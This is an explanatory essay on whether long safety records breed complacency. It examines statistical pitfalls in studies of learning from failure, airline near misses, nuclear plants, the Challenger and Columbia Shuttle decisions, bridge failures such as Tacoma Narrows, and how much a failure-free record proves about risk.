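Many of these studies measure learning by predicting the next outcome from two running totals, the number of past successes and the number of past failures. This method can find effects that don't exist. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tests it on random data. The simulated organization had a fixed 1 percent chance of failure in each of 1,000 attempts, so it neither learned nor grew careless. Yet past failures seemed to make later failures less likely, and past successes seemed to make them more likely. The method correctly found no effect in less than 1 percent of 1,000 such simulations.

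Suppose a company's rocket fails on its 30th and 70th launches. Over the first 30 launches, the number of past failures stays at zero while past successes climb from 0 to 29, so the failure comes when past successes are highest. Over the next 40 launches, past failures stay at one, past successes climb from 29 to 68, and the failure again comes at the peak. This has to happen, because a failure is what ends each stretch. A method that compares launches with the same number of past failures will therefore find that failure follows the most success, which looks just like complacency. Since the failure rate over the whole record isn't rising, the method then has to count each past failure as lowering the risk.

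The article lists the railroad and rocket studies among those that used similar models, but says this doesn't refute them, because other variables in a study may weaken the bias. The bias doesn't determine every result either, since a study of heart surgeons used a similar model and found the reverse. The surgeons did better after their own successes and worse after their own failures. But until someone repeats the rocket analysis with a sounder method, the gap between 89 and 34 percent is weak evidence that success teaches less than failure.

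One sounder method compares each attempt only with the few before it. The article applies this to 111,719 American liver transplants between 1989 and 2011, counting a death within a day of surgery as a failure. About 1 percent of the operations failed. The next patient at the same hospital was about 0.7 percentage points more likely to die within a day after a death than after a successful operation, though the estimate is imprecise. This is the opposite of what we would expect if success quickly made surgeons careless. Whatever caused the first death, such as a problem in the surgical team, may still have been there for the next patient. But the analysis included only the ten operations before each transplant, so it could not detect habits that take years to form.

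### Good years followed by average ones

Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more average ones, weakened the evidence that profits at successful airlines fell because the airlines stuck to old strategies. It is a bigger problem in interpreting accident records, because luck affects accidents more than profits.

Imagine 1,000 identical railroads that each average five accidents a year and never change how they work. In any given year, chance alone would sort them like this:

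| Accidents this year | Number of railroads | Their average this year | Their average next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 125 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| 3 to 7 | 742 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 8 or more | 133 | 8.9 | 5.0 |

The railroads themselves did not change, but accidents tripled among the 125 safest after a very good year and fell by over 40 percent among the 133 worst. A researcher who followed the safest group might wrongly blame complacency, and one who followed the worst might wrongly credit managers with learning from failure.

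Railroads differ in how safe they are, so a good year is partly a sign of a good railroad. Suppose their long-run averages are spread around five accidents a year with a standard deviation of two. We should expect a railroad with one accident this year to have about 3.2 next year. If it has averaged one a year for five years, we should expect about 1.8 a year from then on, because luck affects a five-year average less than a single year's count. Since we would expect that rise from 1 to 1.8 even if nobody's behavior had changed, a researcher would have to find a rise to clearly more than 1.8 to show complacency.

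The same caution applies to the nuclear plants. Marcus and Nichols cite an earlier comparison in which the worst ten plants averaged 2.7 significant events a year and the best fourteen averaged 0.23. That gap would probably narrow somewhat in later years even if the worst plants did not reform and the best did not grow careless.

### Whether caution fades after an accident

Another way to study safe periods is to measure how long extra caution lasts after an accident. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) built a theory from NASA's two space shuttle accidents and tested it on drug companies that introduced approved drugs in the United States from 1997 to 2004. According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*, 48 of the 146 companies had a serious drug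 error in that period. Such an error can lead to a drug's withdrawal, a refusal to approve it or a new boxed warning on its label.

The researchers measured attention to safety by drug testing and by the number of scientific articles connected to new clinical trials, and attention to innovation by patent applications. After a serious error, testing and articles increased and patent applications fell significantly. Both effects then faded, which the researchers describe as learning followed by forgetting. UT Austin News says only that this happened "over time". The eight years of data could not capture a much longer swing, such as one lasting the seventeen years between the two shuttle accidents.

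Of the studies of accident records, this one comes closest to measuring a safety margin, because drug testing is part of a drug company's margin. But a return to normal testing is different from a fall below normal. A company that ran ten trials a year, fifteen after a withdrawal, and then ten again may have dropped the extra trials because they had answered the question, or because the regulator was satisfied. The researchers list complacency after a period without serious errors as one cause of forgetting, alongside staff turnover, reorganization, tension with investors and new executives. Repeat errors would help to separate these causes, but there are probably few to study. If errors had occurred at random among the 146 companies, only about nine would have had two or more in eight years, though the number would be higher if some companies were much more prone to them.

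Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, have since turned this theory into a simulation. In their model, a company's attention to safety jumps after a serious error and declines otherwise. Its knowledge follows its attention up or down with a delay, and the less it knows, the more likely the next error becomes. The simulated companies learn and forget in cycles, but the equations guarantee the forgetting, and Liu and Triantis say they add no new data. One result should be tested on real companies. Simulated companies that strongly emphasized safety had fewer errors and therefore learned less from failure. A very safe company might therefore be poorly prepared for its next problem even if it hasn't trimmed its safety margins.

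### Which warnings companies act on

Most safe periods contain many small problems. Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet (2018), in *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, use the term *spurious success* for a faulty process that still ends well, such as a rushed inspection that happens to miss nothing important. Airlines have many spurious successes. The airline researcher Peter Madsen, quoted in Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016), says that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 percent of flights, and that very few of these errors cause an accident.

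Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley's *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (2016) used the records of 64 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 to examine whether safety improved after near misses. Airlines improved after accidents, their own or other airlines', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning. Georgetown McDonough School of Business' *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* explains that airlines learned from near misses in recognized categories that had caused accidents before.

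Researchers cite Southwest Flight 1455 as an example of a missed warning. In March 2000, its pilots made a steep, fast approach to a short runway at Burbank, California, and the plane crashed through a metal fence, crossed a street and stopped near a gas station. Pilots had used the same kind of approach before without an accident.

This supports the laboratory finding that people respond to a near miss only when they see how close it came to disaster. It does not show that harmless-looking near misses make airlines less safe. Under the complacency account, an airline's accident rate should rise after a string of them, but Madsen and colleagues report only that it failed to improve. Their finding about an airline's own accidents is also weak because they compared each airline with itself. An airline that has one accident in ten years will be safer than its own average in the year after that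 accident, even if it has learned nothing. The finding about other airlines' accidents doesn't have this problem.

Marcus and Nichols looked more closely at how warnings reach people. In 1992 and 1994, they interviewed 24 managers at two American nuclear plants, which they called by the pseudonyms Medallion Juncture and Peninsula Haven. The plants used the same reactor technology and had started up at about the same time, but one had a world-class reputation for safety and the other was among the most troubled in the country.

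Medallion Juncture had acted on small warnings without outside pressure. It examined every major component every five years, and when its reactors proved hard to start up, it inspected them more often than the vendor thought necessary. Five of its first six employees still worked there. Then its owner told it to compete with independent power producers, and managers had to cut the budget by as much as 4 percent while the equipment and staff were aging. Work the plant used to plan for now came as a series of surprises. New instruments also let operators pay less attention, and when a problem developed, some staff noticed it but those in charge didn't acknowledge it. Marcus and Nichols say the new conditions "permitted overconfidence".

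This confidence was in an instrument and came after the budget cuts, so it can't have caused them. Marcus and Nichols suggest that successful organizations may come to trust their old routines too much, but the plant's history supports the financial explanation at least as strongly.

After the decline, the plant acted mainly on warnings from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission sent a special investigation team, and the plant changed equipment, improved training for unusual operations and clarified who was in command. The plant also began reporting on its human errors twice a year, but the commission didn't think these changes were enough.

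Peninsula Haven ignored warnings that were much more specific. Before an incident severely damaged equipment in one of its reactors, studies had identified the mistake an operator might make, and the plant had promised to fix the problem but hadn't done so. It then argued that the vendor had never recommended preventive maintenance, but the regulator rejected that argument. Peninsula Haven had no long safe record that could explain this failure.

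These histories are detailed, but they depend on managers' recollections, and Marcus and Nichols chose the two plants because they were extreme cases. The histories show how a good plant can lose its margin after its funding is cut, but not how often a good record leads managers to cut funding.

### Few accidents and few records of margins

Serious accidents are so rare that even a real effect of complacency would be hard to detect. Suppose 50 airlines have just had several excellent years, and each has a 2 percent chance of a major accident in any year. Over the next five years, we would expect five accidents if their behavior didn't change and 7.5 if complacency raised the risk by half. But an unchanged group would have seven or more accidents about 24 percent of the time, and a complacent group would have seven or fewer about half the time, so the number of accidents often wouldn't show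 whether complacency had raised the risk.

Researchers can count near misses instead of accidents because near misses are more common, but the counts can be hard to interpret. Georgetown McDonough School of Business describes one month of data on aircraft moving around four airports. No two aircraft collided on a taxiway, but some came within three seconds of a possible collision.

| Airport | Times within 3 seconds | Interactions between aircraft | Per 100,000 interactions |
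|---|---|---|---|
| New York (JFK) | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
| Minneapolis-St. Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |

The school says that aircraft at Atlanta were in this situation 31 percent more often than at Minneapolis, but by these counts they were in it about 11 percent less often per interaction. The researchers also ask whether frequent close encounters would show that Atlanta was more dangerous or that its controllers were better at handling aircraft close together. A safety manager who asked the same question about a rising number of near misses could use either answer to justify the next decision.

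The railroad, rocket and airline studies also relate later accidents to earlier events without tracking safety margins in between. An airline whose accidents increased after ten good years might have cut inspections, hired many new pilots, started flying to more difficult airports or had bad luck. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need yearly records of inspections, staffing and spare equipment, which companies seldom publish.

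A regulator required the nuclear industry to keep some of these records. In the late 1980s even plants that were not on the regulator's watch list raised their operations and maintenance spending, so a good record did not generally lead to lower spending. But Marcus and Nichols report that regulation accounted for more than half of the rise in this spending between 1974 and 1989, so managers may have had little freedom to cut it. Spending is also a crude measure of safety margins, because old plants cost more to keep equally safe.

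Long-run trends are another reason to doubt that good safety records usually make industries careless. According to Dahlin and colleagues, the risk of dying in a car accident fell by about half over 25 years, and the risk of train accidents fell by 70 percent. Industries would struggle to improve for that long if every safe period led to a lasting rise in accidents. But national figures combine many companies and also reflect better technology and stricter rules, so they could keep falling while a few companies with excellent records let their safety margins shrink.

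## The Space Shuttle and bridge failures

The inquiries into the loss of two American Space Shuttles recorded in detail why people accepted smaller safety margins, which accident statistics rarely show. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard, after hot gas leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. Starbuck and Milliken, and later Vaughan, built their theories on this case.

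### What the joint was supposed to do

The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built each booster in steel segments so it could ship them by rail from Utah to Florida. Crews then stacked the segments, fitting a tongue on the rim of one into a groove on the next. Each of these *field joints* contained two rubber O-rings, just over a quarter of an inch thick, and putty to shield the rings from heat. When the motor lit, gas pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap and seal it, with the second ring as a backup.

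Thiokol borrowed much of the design from the Titan III, a very reliable rocket with one O-ring in each joint. But the Shuttle's motor was wider and ran at a pressure one-third higher, and the Titan's insulation fitted tightly enough to keep most of the gas away from the ring. In a 1977 pressure test, the Shuttle joint opened under load, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. According to the Presidential Commission, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reported that making no change was "unacceptable". In a 1978 memo, Marshall's engineers warned of leaks and "catastrophic failure". Thiokol disputed the measurements, and NASA certified the joint in 1980 without redesigning it.

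NASA accepted the flaw before the Shuttle first flew, so successful flights can't explain that first decision. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in NASA's history of Marshall, says that managers there trusted the joint mainly because seven full-scale test firings had gone well. Those tests were easier on the joint than real launches, because workers had crawled inside the assembled test motors and packed extra putty into any holes. The managers also cited the Titan's record, though its joint was different.

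### The reasons for flying again

Before each launch, the contractor and NASA held a series of meetings, called the flight readiness review, that began with engineers and ended with senior officials. The table shows the most important O-ring damage and how participants dealt with it. A nozzle joint connects the motor to its nozzle.

| Flight | Joint temperature | What engineers found afterward | Why NASA kept flying |
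|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd, November 1981 | 70°F | Gas had eaten 0.053 inch into the first ring of a field joint | Engineers blamed holes in the putty, and nobody raised the damage at the next flight's review |
| 6th, April 1983 | 67°F | Heat had reached the first ring in both nozzle joints | Nobody raised it at the next flight's review |
| 10th, February 1984 | 57°F | Gas had eroded rings in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Analysis put the worst possible erosion at 0.090 inch, and a test ring had sealed with 0.095 inch missing |
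| 15th, January 1985 | 53°F | Soot had passed the first ring in two field joints, and heat had reached a second ring | The erosion was within past experience, such cold was rare, and the second ring was a backup |
| 17th, April 1985 | 75°F | A nozzle joint's first ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inch, and its second ring had lost 0.032 inch | Engineers blamed a leak test done at too low a pressure, and raised the pressure |

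The original standard allowed no erosion. After the tenth flight, Marshall and Thiokol replaced it with one that accepted some erosion, with a margin of about 5 percent, the difference between 0.090 and 0.095 inch. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, later told the commission that the margin was a factor of two and a half. He had divided 0.125 inch, the erosion at which a ring still sealed in a later test, by 0.053 inch, the worst field-joint erosion in flight.

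The seventeenth flight should have made NASA doubt the analysis as well as the joint. The nozzle ring had lost nearly twice the maximum that the analysis allowed. Mulloy explained that the maximum applied only to rings that had sealed, and this one had not. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, replied that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, NASA should have doubted it for the field joint too. Mulloy imposed a formal launch constraint, which is supposed to stop flights until engineers solve a problem or show that it won't recur, but he then waived it for six flights in a row, ending with *Challenger*'s final flight.

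Meanwhile, NASA was changing the boosters to carry heavier loads. The sixth flight was the first with a lighter steel case, and later motors ran at higher pressure to give more thrust. The manufacturer of the original putty stopped making it, and from the eighth flight NASA used a replacement that protected the rings less well. Crews tested for leaks by pumping gas between the two rings, but the new putty could hide a faulty ring, so engineers raised the test pressure from 50 pounds per square inch to 100 and then 200.

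The stronger leak test blew holes in the putty that directed jets of hot gas at the rings. Field joints were damaged on one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the flights after the test pressure reached 200 psi. For nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 percent at the lowest test pressure to 56 and then 88 percent at higher ones. Engineers knew that the test made holes but kept the higher pressure because they wanted proof that each ring could seal. The precaution probably increased the damage, although the new putty and the higher motor pressure may also have contributed.

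Tests for the lighter case also led Marshall's managers to accept in 1982 that the second ring might not seal once the motor reached 40 percent of its maximum pressure. NASA reclassified the joint as a part that had no reliable backup and whose failure could destroy the vehicle, and in March 1983 it waived its own rule requiring a backup. Yet managers at Marshall, Thiokol and NASA headquarters continued to believe that the second ring would work in all but rare cases, and two years later they were still citing it as a reason to fly.

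By mid-1985, some of Thiokol's engineers were alarmed. Roger Boisjoly, an O-ring specialist, warned of "a catastrophe of the highest order" if a field joint behaved as the nozzle joint had. The company set up a task force with five full-time engineers out of a workforce of 2,500. The task force's manager began an October report with the word "HELP!" In August, Thiokol and Marshall had briefed NASA headquarters in detail on the erosion. They recommended working faster on a fix but said it was safe to continue flying.

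### The night before the launch

On the evening of January 27, 1986, Thiokol's engineers expected the joints to be about 30°F the next morning. In a telephone conference with Marshall, they recommended waiting to launch until the joints were at least 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. They argued that a cold ring would be too hard to fill the gap in time, and compared it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In Thiokol's laboratory tests, which imitated the opening of the joint, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal, a ring at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and a ring at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes.

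Some of Marshall's objections were reasonable. Gas had passed the first ring on a flight at 75°F, and four test motors fired between 47 and 52°F had shown no such leak. NASA also had no temperature limit for the joint, and Mulloy thought the night before a launch was a bad time to set one. "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" he asked. Thiokol's managers left the line for half an hour to confer. One of them told the vice president for engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". The company then withdrew its objection, and when a Marshall manager asked for other views, nobody spoke.

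Thiokol's managers later testified that Marshall had in effect asked them to prove the motor would fail, when reviews normally required a contractor to prove that it was ready. Marshall's managers denied this. The Presidential Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety specialist to the conference, and that the officials who made the final decision did not know Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch.

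The engineers had the data to make a better case, but nobody had put it together. The participants looked at the temperatures of the seven flights on which heat had damaged field-joint rings, which ranged from 53 to 75°F with no obvious pattern. In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) reanalyzed the data with the undamaged flights included. All four flights below 65°F had field-joint damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA had recovered. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250.

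Dalal and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that relates temperature to the probability of ring damage. They estimated at least a 13 percent chance of catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F and at least a 2 percent chance at 60°F. These estimates are less certain than the link between temperature and damage, since 31°F is 22 degrees below the coldest flight in the data. Stan Graves, who became chief engineer for the redesigned booster motor, doubts that the link would have been clear to managers at the time. In *Creating a World Class Safety Culture* (2020), he distinguishes erosion by a jet of gas, which doesn't depend on temperature, from gas leaking past an unsealed ring, which does. Only two flights had the second kind of damage in a field joint, one at 53°F and one at 75°F.

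Tests after the accident also showed that neither side had understood the joint. The putty could briefly hold back the motor's pressure, so the joint had already opened by the time the gas reached the ring. Better statistics would have given the engineers a strong reason to wait, even though their explanation was wrong.

### Past flights as evidence

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman found that reviewers often accepted a danger again because "the same risk was flown before without failure". He argued that any erosion of the O-rings showed something was wrong, since the design allowed none. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because a ring failed only when cut about three times as deep as the erosion they had seen. Feynman replied that if a bridge beam cracks one-third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the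 engineers didn't intend the beam to crack.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) disputes Feynman's comparison of the launches to Russian roulette because a person playing that game knows the next shot may be fatal, whereas NASA's staff judged each launch separately and thought it was safe. This objection concerns what the staff believed and does not make their inference any better.

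Feynman also found that NASA's working engineers put the risk of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one. About 1 in 25 solid-fuel rockets of all kinds had failed, and Feynman thought that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Although 24 safe flights could not show which estimate was right, the other evidence favored the engineers. NASA eventually flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68.

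The managers' number was not based on any calculation. In *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering*, Jones (2019) traces this to the Apollo moon program of the 1960s. Early in Apollo, planners calculated that 30 astronauts would die before three returned safely from the moon. NASA's head feared that publishing such numbers would do "irreparable harm", and the agency stopped doing numerical risk analysis. Apollo then landed six crews on the moon without losing anyone in space.

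Jones argues that NASA drew the wrong conclusion from this success. Apollo's staff had worked obsessively to reduce risk because they expected deaths, and their success made the original estimate look foolish. Apollo's head of reliability and safety decided that "statistics don't count for anything". The Shuttle's designers then placed the crew beside the fuel tank instead of above it and left out the launch escape system. When a contractor estimated that boosters like the Shuttle's failed about once in 40 flights, the NASA office that had commissioned the study substituted 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000.

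This is a useful addition to the complacency argument, because people may dismiss a warning after heeding it brings success. But Jones's own chronology shows that NASA dropped the risk analysis to protect its public support, before any moon landing could have made it confident. Jones also says that the Shuttle's designers accepted the risky layout to save money and weight and to win approval for the program. Apollo's success may have made that choice easier to defend, but NASA might have made the same choice even if it had still been calculating risks.

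### Foam strikes and *Columbia*

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s external fuel tank and hit the left wing 81.9 seconds after launch. The wing failed during reentry on February 1, and all seven astronauts died.

The Shuttle's design did not allow for foam strikes, but NASA had expected some damage to the heat-resistant tiles from the beginning and had budgeted for replacing them, so foam damage looked like a maintenance cost. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, foam had come off the ramp that shed the fatal piece on about 10 percent of the flights with usable images. NASA used to record each such loss as an in-flight anomaly and close the case after a corrective step. When a large piece came off in October 2002, managers gave it a lower status and later postponed the deadline for action until after *Columbia*'s flight.

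In a passage that Jones quotes, the board lists "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices" among the causes, along with years of tight budgets and schedule pressure. The board found no series of memos expressing concern about foam like the one Thiokol's engineers had written about the O-rings.

Graves was at the review that cleared the flight after the October foam loss. He thought the presentation on foam was terrible and told a colleague in the hall that he would have voted against flying if he had been on the board. But when the chair polled the room, he answered "Go" like everyone else. Experts in one part of the Shuttle seldom challenged another team, so a unanimous vote didn't mean that everyone was confident. He also points out that managers knew the mass and speed of the foam. A 1.7-pound piece moving at 550 miles per hour has about as much energy as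 a one-tonne car at 15 miles per hour, which he estimates is about a hundred times the energy needed to damage the wing's leading edge.

### Complacency, money, schedule and statistics

The commission blamed the *Challenger* accident partly on the program's cost. Thiokol ranked last of four bidders on design, development and verification in 1973, and NASA chose it mainly because it was the cheapest. According to *The Challenger Accident*, the contract offered up to 14 percent of its value for saving money and delivering on time, but no more than 1 percent for a good safety record. To get extra money for the O-ring task force, Thiokol would have had to admit that its design had failed.

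Schedule pressure was also strong. Graves counts 13 launches and two test firings in the 15 months before the accident, or about one launch every five weeks, and calls the pace "incomprehensible". In later years the Shuttle usually flew four to six times a year. Engineers had a few weeks to inspect the last flight's boosters and justify the next launch, so they had little time to look for a trend across flights. NASA had already postponed *Challenger*'s launch four times.

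The documents and testimony show that most of the managers were not worried about the joint. Money and schedule do not explain why they thought it was safe. A senior headquarters official recalled that people considered the boosters "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program". *The Challenger Accident* concludes that managers failed to pass on bad news because they were confident, not because they were hiding it.

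The change in reporting rules is the clearest sign that success itself reduced a margin. NASA declared the Shuttle "operational" after its fourth flight, in 1982. The next year it simplified reporting to suit the new phase, and Marshall no longer had to send the program office in Houston reports on hardware for which Marshall alone was responsible. A NASA investigation after the accident found that the final review before each launch had become a ritual. Meetings were often short, and key officials failed to attend, partly because the Shuttle had already proved that it could fly. These changes reduced checking after a period of success, though the new rules also saved work and so fitted the budget.

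Marshall did order 72 new case segments in July 1985, with a lip that would stop the joint from opening. According to Graves, the fixes would have been in place by the middle of 1986. The managers wrongly thought they could keep flying in the meantime, based partly on earlier flights and partly on calculations, laboratory tests and a faulty comparison of temperatures. Confidence probably made them less likely to question the data, but money and schedule made it harder to act on any doubt. The records of one accident can't show whether removing any single cause would have prevented it.

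Other parts of the Shuttle offer a small comparison. Feynman examined the main engines, which had worked perfectly on *Challenger*'s last flight, to see whether standards had slipped there too. NASA had originally limited an engine to half the time that two sample engines had run without failure. When cracks appeared in turbine blades, officials set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the point at which they had first found cracks, and stopped counting a crack as a failure. Standards had weakened much as they had for the boosters, but no main engine ever destroyed a Shuttle. Years of success had not made NASA careless about every hazard, however. The board investigating *Columbia* found that the agency had grounded the fleet, sometimes for months, over faulty wiring and cracked metal parts that could clearly cause a disaster.

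### A bridge failure every thirty years

Structural engineers have a longer record of taking successful designs too far. In *Structural Accidents and Their Causes* (1977), the British engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker noticed that major bridge failures had happened about thirty years apart, each involving a different type of bridge.

| Year | Bridge | Type | Effect that designers had overlooked or underestimated |
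|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, England | Cast-iron beams braced with iron rods | Sideways twisting of the beams |
| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | Iron trusses on tall piers | Force of the wind |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Steel cantilever | Buckling under the bridge's own weight |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | Suspension bridge | Movement caused by wind |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales | Steel box girder | Buckling of thin plates |

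In this account, engineers begin cautiously with a new type of bridge. As the first ones succeed, they make later ones longer, lighter or cheaper, using rules that have worked so far. Eventually an effect that was too small to matter in the early bridges becomes large enough to destroy one. The engineers' calculations never included this effect, so they didn't know that some of the margin they removed had been protecting against it.

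The American engineer Henry Petroski made the thirty-year pattern widely known in books such as *Design Paradigms* (1994). He suggested that thirty years is about one professional generation. The engineers who develop a type of bridge know its uncertainties, but their successors inherit the formulas and a record of success. His account extends the rival explanation, that people who knew the hazard have left, to a whole profession.

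### Tacoma Narrows

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed into the water four months later. Its 2,800-foot span was the third longest in the world, but the bridge was very narrow because it carried only two lanes.

Early suspension bridges often moved violently in the wind, and storms damaged several. Wind wrecked the 1,010-foot span at Wheeling, Virginia, in 1854. Designers such as John Roebling, who planned the Brooklyn Bridge, responded by making their decks heavy and stiff. In the early twentieth century, engineers adopted deflection theory, a more accurate method for calculating how the cables and deck share a load. A heavy cable under tension resists being pulled out of shape, so it provides much of the stiffness that engineers had previously built into the deck. The theory showed correctly that long, heavy bridges could carry traffic on much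 shallower decks.

A useful measure of a bridge's slenderness is the length of its main span divided by the depth of the girders or trusses that stiffen the deck.

| Bridge | Opened | Main span | Depth | Span divided by depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williamsburg, New York | 1903 | 1,600 ft | 40 ft | 40 |
| Golden Gate, San Francisco | 1937 | 4,200 ft | 25 ft | 168 |
| Bronx–Whitestone, New York | 1939 | 2,300 ft | 11 ft | 209 |
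| Tacoma Narrows | 1940 | 2,800 ft | 8 ft | 350 |
| Tacoma Narrows, replacement | 1950 | 2,800 ft | 33 ft | 85 |

Washington State's engineers had planned 25-foot-deep trusses for the deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. Leon Moisseiff, a leading expert on deflection theory who had advised on the Golden Gate Bridge, proposed solid girders only 8 feet deep, which saved several million dollars. His theory dealt with steady loads, and by that standard the bridge was strong enough. But the theory didn't cover how wind flowing around a light deck with solid sides can add energy to the deck's movement.

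The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge moved up and down in light winds even before the bridge opened. The Bronx–Whitestone Bridge and other recent slender bridges had also moved, though less, and engineers had treated the motion as a comfort problem. At Tacoma they added cables and hydraulic buffers, which didn't stop the motion, and hired Frederick Farquharson of the University of Washington to test models. Only days before the collapse, he suggested cutting holes in the girders or adding curved panels to smooth the airflow. On November 7, in a wind of about 42 miles per hour, a cable fitting slipped and the deck began to twist. It broke apart within about an hour.

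Past success influenced the design, since Moisseiff's reputation and the record of earlier bridges made the shallow girders look safe. Money also influenced it, because the state was poor, expected little traffic and wanted a cheap bridge. Ignorance was probably the most important factor, since nobody involved in the design had a theory that predicted the twisting. After the bridge opened, the engineers acted promptly on the warnings but misjudged how much time they had, much as NASA's managers did with the new booster segments.

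### Whether the thirty-year interval is real

The intervals between the failures Sibly and Walker list are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years, which looks too regular to be a coincidence. If these were the only five major failures in 130 years and they fell at random, the chance of all four gaps being between 28 and 33 years would be about 3 in 100,000.

Other famous collapses in the same period include Angers in France (1850), Wheeling (1854), Ashtabula in Ohio (1876), Münchenstein in Switzerland (1891), Hasselt in Belgium (1938), the Second Narrows Bridge in Vancouver (1958) and the Silver Bridge between Ohio and West Virginia (1967). A longer list makes it much easier to find five evenly spaced failures. If we scattered 15 failures at random over 130 years and repeated this a thousand times, we would expect to find about 100 sets of five with gaps of 28 to 33 years. With 20 failures, we would expect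 about 500. Gaps of 20 or 25 years would have looked just as striking, so some apparent cycle would often turn up by chance.

Sibly and Walker chose their bridges because each represented a type that engineers had stretched, but this rule leaves a lot of room for judgment. The Silver Bridge hung from chains with only two steel bars in each link, so the failure of one bar brought down the whole bridge and killed 46 people. Its safety margin had been trimmed, and including it would put a failure three years before Milford Haven. Trimming margins could therefore be a common cause of bridge failures even though the regular interval between them is not real.

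A pattern found in past bridge failures should also predict new ones. Petroski suggested that the next major failure might come around 2000 and might involve cable-stayed bridges, whose decks hang from straight cables attached to towers and whose spans were growing quickly. No such collapse occurred. London's Millennium Bridge, a very shallow suspension footbridge, swayed alarmingly when crowds walked over it in June 2000, and in *Success through Failure* (2006) Petroski counted it as fitting the pattern. But it was not cable-stayed, it did not fall, and engineers cured the sway with dampers. The next deadly collapse of a major American bridge, in Minneapolis in 2007, involved undersized connecting plates in a conventional truss bridge from the 1960s.

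The list of failures also leaves out the designs that engineers stretched successfully. The Severn Bridge between England and Wales, which opened in 1966, has a main span of 3,240 feet and a deck about 10 feet deep, making it almost as slender as the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge. Its designers tested the shape in a wind tunnel and streamlined the deck so that wind would flow smoothly around it, and the bridge is still in use. Nobody has counted how many stretched designs stood for each one that fell, so we can't infer from the famous collapses how dangerous it is to make a successful design lighter. The collapses do suggest that the danger depends heavily on whether engineers have tested the new design for effects they could ignore in the old one.

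## How much a clean record proves

How far a clean safety record justifies a smaller margin depends on how many uses the record covers and whether future uses will resemble past ones.

### Estimating a failure rate from no failures

Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of serious failure every time someone uses it, and one use doesn't affect the next. The chance of *n* uses without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians often look for the value of *p* at which a record this clean would occur only one time in twenty. That value is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate:

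upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than about 20 uses, 3/*n* is close enough, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. So 300 clean uses make a failure rate above 1 percent implausible.

The upper bound is the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well, not the best guess. A Bayesian calculation produces a best guess by starting with a belief about *p*, called the prior, and revising it using the evidence. If the prior is *uniform*, meaning that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the estimate after *n* clean uses is 1/(*n* + 2).

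| Clean uses | Exact 95% upper bound | Shortcut, 3/*n* | Bayesian estimate, 1/(*n* + 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 8.3% |
| 24 | 11.7% | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.03% | 0.010% |

A uniform prior puts the chance of failure on the first use at one-half, which is far too high for most engineered systems. People with good reasons to expect a lower rate should start with a lower estimate, but they then have to defend those reasons, because a short record will do little to correct the estimate if it is wrong.

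### The 24 flights before *Challenger*

NASA had flown the Shuttle 24 times without losing one before *Challenger*'s last launch. For the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight, that record gives an estimate of about 4 percent and an upper bound of about 12 percent. The engineers' figure of 1 in 100 and the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 are both well below the bound, so the record rules out neither.

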